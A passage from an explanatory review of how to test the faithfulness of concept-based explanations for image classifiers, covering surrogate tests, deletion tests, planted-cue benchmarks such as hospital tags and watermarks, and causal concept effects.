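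Kumar and Ahuja attribute the problem to two features of the methods. Most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class, so the concepts for "truck" work badly on a photograph of a car and give the wrong score for "truck". Some also need a leftover component that readers can't interpret to reproduce the network's output, so Kumar and Ahuja set this component to zero in MCD.

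Part of the error may come from the scale of the importances. ICE's importances are TCAV scores, which count how often a concept raises the class score and were not designed to be used as multipliers. If the importances are too small, multiplying by them would bring the class scores closer together and spread the probability over 101 classes, even if the right class still had the highest score. CRAFT's 91% agreement and probability error of 0.878 would be consistent with this. Rescaling the importances before the test would show how much of the error remains. Even so, a reader can't recover the network's output from importances on the wrong scale, and SURF is designed to measure that failure.

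### The argument over deletion

Four of the seven methods originally came with deletion tests, which remove the most important concepts first and count a bigger drop in performance as a sign of faithfulness. The results can't be compared because the tests remove concepts in such different ways. One greys out pixels, another inpaints them, and others set weights or concept activations to zero.

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether, for two reasons. The first is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting it to zero, the usual method, may leave some of it behind or disturb other concepts. The second is that deletion can produce images or activations unlike any the network normally handles, and its output on them may mean little. They cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on such unnatural inputs to hide its dependence on features it still used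 for ordinary inputs.

Both objections apply to the sets of Canizales and colleagues, and more strongly to the abductive ones. Testing whether "taxi" alone is sufficient means erasing 299 of the 300 concepts, which leaves activations that no photograph would produce. Testing a contrastive set of two concepts requires a much smaller change. The second objection is somewhat weaker at the last layer, because the rest of the network is only a weighted sum and can't respond erratically to a strange input.

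A good argument for preferring interventions is that a surrogate shows only that an explanation reproduces the output on the images tested, which an explanation can do with the wrong concept. Suppose the score for "car" is 3 times the activation for road, and wheels and road have equal activations in every test image. An explanation that gives wheels an importance of 3 then has zero error. As with rules from annotated images, the mistake can show up only in an image where the two activations differ, and editing an image can produce one.

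Random masks of the same size and swaps within a class, described in earlier sections, also partly measure the difficulties with deletion by estimating the damage done by the edit. An explanation of a car classifier should be tested both with a surrogate, to check whether the list of concepts leaves much out, and with controlled edits, to check whether the listed concepts are the ones that matter.

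### Using the surrogate test on graph concepts

The benchmark covers only discovered concepts in a network's final layer. SURF doesn't extend to earlier layers as it stands, because the computation from there to the output isn't linear. Applying it to concepts from a knowledge graph would be an extension, though a fairly natural one:

1. Find a direction in the final layer for each concept, such as wheel, window and door, and compute its activation in each image.
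2. Fit importances so that the weighted sum matches the classifier's own scores, not the correct labels.
3. Measure the score error and the probability error on new images.
4. Repeat with the same number of random directions.

A large error would mean that wheels, windows and doors, as measured, don't account for the classifier's scores, and that the road or some other cue may be missing from the list.

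A small error would still need the comparison in step 4, because random directions could probably reproduce a classifier's scores too. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that converted models with random directions classified almost as well as those with real concepts. SURF also doesn't test the concepts' names. Its perfect explanation of "car" is a single concept, the network's own direction for "car", which would tell a reader nothing. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend pairing the measure with a separate study of whether people can interpret the concepts. The same caution applies to designs such as FaCT, whose contributions add up to the score by construction.

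### One average can hide a bad concept

A single score for a whole explanation can also hide large differences between its concepts. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) measured these differences on 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four collections. They audited two systems that report on three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL gives written answers to questions about images.

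They divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations of them, and recorded how each concept's score changed. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how strongly a mask affected a concept's evidence and how much that concept's score changed. The table gives the range of this correlation across the four collections.

| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
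|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Neither system was better throughout. Qwen2.5-VL's score for vessels followed the evidence fairly well in all four collections, but its scores for the other two concepts often barely did. The vessel result may overstate how well it recognizes vessels, because they spread across most of the retina. Hiding more of them usually hides more of the photograph, so a score that changed whenever the picture got darker would also correlate with the evidence.

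Mollapour and colleagues also fitted a surrogate to predict each concept's score from the pattern of masks. A good fit didn't always mean high faithfulness. For Qwen2.5-VL on one collection, the surrogate explained 74% of the variation in the optic disc's score, but the faithfulness correlation was 0.17. For vessels, it explained 6% of the variation, and the correlation was 0.59. They acknowledge that neither a good fit nor a high correlation proves that a concept caused the output, and they recommend adding causal interventions.

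Their audit also tests only whether a score named "vessels" responds to vessels, not whether any diagnosis depends on that score. The equivalent for a car classifier would be to check the wheel, window and door scores separately against masked photographs before using them in a surrogate, because the set could score well overall even if the wheel score mostly responds to the road.

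## Testing the methods on classifiers whose cues are known

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary car classifier relies on, so an explanation of it can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can get around this by training a classifier on a cue they choose and checking whether an explanation method finds it. Kim and colleagues did this with captions printed on pictures of cabs, and Mohammad and Younis did it with hulls grafted onto ships.

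### Planting a watermark

Suppose we want to know whether a method would catch a classifier that recognises cars by a dealer's watermark. The full test has four steps:

1. Add the watermark to the car pictures in the training set, and to no others, and train a classifier.
2. Add the watermark to pictures of boats and count how many labels change to "car".
3. Train a second classifier on the same pictures without watermarks, and explain both classifiers.
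4. Give the explanations to someone who doesn't know about the watermark.

The second step is needed because networks can ignore a planted cue. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, yet the network ignored colour. Without this check, a method that correctly left colour out of its explanation would have failed the test. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) includes the check in its scoring by requiring a method to name the planted sound only if the classifier does significantly better on test recordings that contain it.

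The clean classifier in step 3 catches methods that report anything conspicuous, whether or not the classifier uses it.

Step 4 guards against analysts reading the known answer into the results. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested its method on eight pairs of planted features. For two pairs, the concept names the researchers expected to matter were not significant. For striped against solid shapes, the top-ranked names were "bars" and "cube", which the researchers considered sensible because every shape in those images was rectangular. "Bars" is a fair description of stripes, but someone who didn't know the answer would probably not have guessed that "cube" meant "solid".

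### A hospital tag that nobody mentions

The study that follows these steps most closely is a few years old. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, worked with X-rays of hands (to estimate a child's stage of development), X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To check that a classifier had learned the cue, they took images without it that the classifier placed in other classes, and computed

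spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added / all these images

A classifier counted as dependent on the cue if it scored above 0.85. A normal classifier had to score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

The TCAV concepts were six bones and joints that a radiologist would inspect in a hand X-ray, plus the planted cues. TCAV revealed the dependence on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested that cue as a concept. It didn't reveal the dependence on blur, even when they tested for blur directly.

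They then simulated a user who doesn't suspect the cue and looks only at the scores for the bones and joints. For all three cues, these scores did not differ significantly between dependent and normal classifiers. This suggests that a radiologist who checked six sensible concepts would have had no warning about the tag, though it doesn't prove that the scores were the same.

The researchers also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, but their evidence is hard to follow. They report no significant difference between normal and dependent classifiers on images with the tag, which by their own definition would indicate false alarms.

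The heatmaps did raise false alarms. The researchers scored each one on its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For the simplest heatmap method on hand X-rays, the score was 0.65 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.56 for classifiers that ignored it. On dogs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the heatmaps marked the tag slightly better when the classifier ignored it.

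Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible planted cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Not warned, normal classifier | Not warned, dependent classifier | Warned, normal classifier | Warned, dependent classifier |
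|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned group with TCAV scores rejected the dependent classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning. The medians suggest TCAV may have helped slightly, since unwarned users who saw its scores also rated the dependent classifier one point below the normal one. But one point may not mean much, because warned people who saw only predictions preferred the dependent classifier by the same margin, and they had no explanation to mislead them. A rating of 3 also indicates hesitation, which might not stop anyone from deploying the classifier.

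### A detector that has seen the answer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than Adebayo and colleagues found. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 dependent and 100 clean classifiers on computer-generated images of simple shapes. They then trained a detector to tell from an explanation which kind of classifier it came from, using 70 classifiers of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

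| Explanation | Detector's accuracy, dSprites images | Detector's accuracy, 3dshapes images |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the dependent classifiers could be identified from their heatmaps at least 98% of the time. This held even for images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it, although a person looking at those heatmaps would see nothing wrong.

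The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see this information. Their detector could detect it, but it had been trained on 140 classifiers already sorted into dependent and clean, so in practice it had examples of how this particular cue affects an explanation. Someone with one suspicious car classifier doesn't have 70 others with the same watermark problem to train such a detector on.

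Concept explanations gave the detector the least information in most of these comparisons. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a concept explanation consists of only a few numbers, while a heatmap has one for every pixel. Concept explanations are readable because they are short, but this also means they leave out traces of a cue that isn't on the concept list.

### The causal concept effect

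A concept can be on the list and still get the wrong score, because it tends to appear together with the class. Goyal and colleagues defined a measure that avoids this, the causal concept effect:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, E is the average over images, and do(C = 1) means putting concept C into the image while leaving everything else as it was. They compared it with a measure of association:

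ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

For roads and cars, ConExp compares photographs that happen to show a road with photographs that don't, while CaCE compares each photograph with a copy that differs only in the road.

ConExp and CaCE can differ on the bar images. Suppose a network labels every bar correctly by its orientation and ignores colour. If there are equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, and 60% of the horizontal ones and 40% of the vertical ones are red, then 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. For the label "horizontal", ConExp for red is therefore 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. CaCE is zero because repainting a bar doesn't change the network's output. On a real network, Goyal and colleagues measured a ConExp of 0.21 and a CaCE of 0.00.

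They also pasted an object from one photograph onto pictures of bathrooms and showers, so they could compute the exact CaCE by leaving the object out. In the table, the cue is the colour red for bars and the pasted object for rooms. The estimated CaCE comes from generated images.

| Images | Share with the cue in each class | Exact CaCE | Estimated CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
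| Bars | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

ConExp overestimated the effect in every row. TCAV isn't meant to estimate the size of an effect, so its numbers can't be compared directly with the others. It ranks the classifiers correctly within the bars and within the rooms, but it gives a score of 0.76 to a colour the network ignores, and it barely separates a moderate effect from one twice as large.

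Goyal and colleagues blame the correlation between colour and class. A likely mechanism is the one that mixed wheels with road in an earlier section. If most of the red example bars are horizontal, the vector for "red" partly points towards "horizontal". This would also explain why Adebayo and colleagues found fewer problems with false alarms, since their normal classifiers were trained on data in which the tag had no connection to any class. Been Kim, who introduced TCAV with colleagues, co-authored both papers.

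Computing the exact CaCE requires control over how the images are made. For other images, the researchers trained a generator to produce pairs that differ only in the concept. When the model generated both images from scratch, the estimates were close to the exact values, as the table shows. When it started from a real image and changed the concept, the estimates were often much too low, at 0.30 instead of 0.58 and 0.04 instead of 0.39 for the last two kinds of bars in the table. Explaining a particular photograph requires this second method.

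A generator can also change more than intended. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives the example of edits to a face that also slightly alter the person's apparent age. If the person is close to the boundary between "young" and "old", the change in age may change the label, and the explanation may wrongly attribute this to the intended edit.

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for such problems. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should produce a large effect. On coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second uses a dummy concept assigned at random, which should produce no effect, and on the same digits it produced 0.003. Failing these checks would be a good reason to discard the estimates, but passing them doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

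### Birds with removable parts

Testing part-based explanations requires a classifier whose reliance on each part can be measured without grey patches or inpainting. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) makes this possible with computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The designs for these parts allow 2,592 combinations, and the researchers picked 50 at random as species. They can generate any bird again without a given part, such as its beak, leaving no hole or seam.

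A bird without a beak would still be off-distribution for a network trained only on complete birds. The researchers therefore removed random parts from half of the 50,000 training images and trained the network to accept every species that matched the parts still visible. This largely solves the problem of off-distribution images, but only for networks trained this way. It doesn't help with an existing car classifier that was never trained on cars without wheels.

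They tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. The table shows three of the tests for Grad-CAM, the method HOLMES uses to place its masks. The ranking score compares the explanation's ranking of the parts by importance with their ranking by how much the class score drops when each is removed. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0.5 when they are unrelated.

| Network | Label stays when only the parts marked important remain | Label changes when those parts are removed | Ranking score |
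|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97% | 93% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 74% | 69% | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67% | 68% | 0.70 |

Grad-CAM found the important parts much more reliably on VGG16 than on the other two networks. Dibitonto and colleagues tested HOLMES only on VGG16, so its masks might be worse on a newer network.

Every method was weak at ranking concepts by importance. The best score was 0.79, and the five general-purpose methods that could be scored on ResNet-50 got between 0.53 and 0.59, little better than a random order. An explanation that lists wheels above windows may therefore be right that both matter but have them in the wrong order.

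Some of this weakness may come from the test itself. There are so few species that four of a bird's five parts are usually enough to identify it. Even without the tail, which has the most designs, the other four parts fit only one species about 86% of the time. The measured drops may therefore be small and their order fairly arbitrary, as with a classifier that needs either wheels or windows. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes a model that treats each part separately, and that real networks may not.

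### A planted colour and a vocabulary of facts

None of the methods in these four studies took its concepts from a knowledge graph. The closest thing to a known-cue test for such concepts is the CLEVR-Hans3 experiment by Liartis and colleagues, described in the section on rules. In that experiment, the rule for class 1 included the planted grey cube.

We can use the published numbers to check that the network had learned the colour. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) reports 750 test images per class, and *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) says that objects in these images come in eight colours. If all eight are equally likely, about 94 of the 750 test images in class 1 should have a grey cube. Without its needless condition, the rule matched 93 images, and the network put all of them in class 1. The network put only 125 images in that class in total, so it must have missed most of the 750.

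The method therefore found the planted cue, and the network was using it. However, the experiment had no clean network for comparison, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The image descriptions also included every object's colour. A rule search can't find a cue that the descriptions leave out, and an ordinary list of a photograph's contents would probably leave out a watermark.

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) also explains labels with rules over named concepts. Its synthetic benchmark has three classes, 16 concepts and six rules, and the data behind each generated image determine which rule is correct. But the paper states that the evaluation doesn't separate the concepts from possible shortcuts in the background. The correct rule is the one that produced the labels, but a network might have learned to predict them from something else.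 Step 2 is meant to close this gap.

Another recent benchmark, *CBX-Bench* (2026), uses AI models to rate the explanations of concept bottleneck models from 1 to 9, without planting a cue. The instructions to the raters define faithfulness partly by whether the concept weights look plausible, which is the confusion between faithfulness and plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

### When the cue isn't on the list

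*Hide and Seek* (2026) suggests that it may be possible to notice a cue without naming it. It planted a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%, and measured how strongly its method attributed the predictions to real concepts. It compared these attributions with an accuracy gap that is near zero when there is no shortcut and becomes more negative as the classifier relies more on the shortcut. The attributions and the gap fell together, with a correlation of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes.

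This differs from Adebayo and colleagues' finding that TCAV scores for ordinary concepts gave no clear sign of trouble. The newer result doesn't overturn the older one, because the methods and images are different. The newer result also depends on comparing classifiers. Someone with a single car classifier whose attribution to wheels is 0.2 can't tell whether that is low without comparing it to a version they know is clean.

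The candidate concepts can also come from the network itself. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) finds the internal concept with the most influence on a class score, then looks for others that feed into it and may be spurious. The paper gives examples for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird", but they come from an ordinary ImageNet network whose cues are not known in advance, so an intervention would have to confirm each one.

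Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of ACE, the older discovery method. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur. Tarmac might be easier to isolate because it covers more of a photograph than a tag does, but the result shows that automatic discovery can miss even a cue with sharp edges.

The tag should have been one of the easier cues to find because it looks much the same in every image and has nothing to do with the bones. A road should be harder to find because it varies between photographs, touches the wheels, and appears with most cars but not all. A method that misses the tag is therefore unlikely to do better with roads, and one that finds it still needs a harder test.

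That test could use a cue more like the one we suspect. To find out whether a method can separate wheels from roads, we could paste cars and boats onto various backgrounds, with roads behind 95% of the cars and 5% of the boats, remove the wheels from half of the cars, and train a classifier on the results. Swapping the backgrounds in test images would show how much the classifier relies on roads. Removing the wheels would show how much it relies on wheels, and these images would not be unfamiliar because it was trained on cars without wheels. The method passes if its scores for "wheel" and "road" match those two measurements, and if the scores change as the measurements do for a second classifier trained with roads behind half of the cars and half of the boats.
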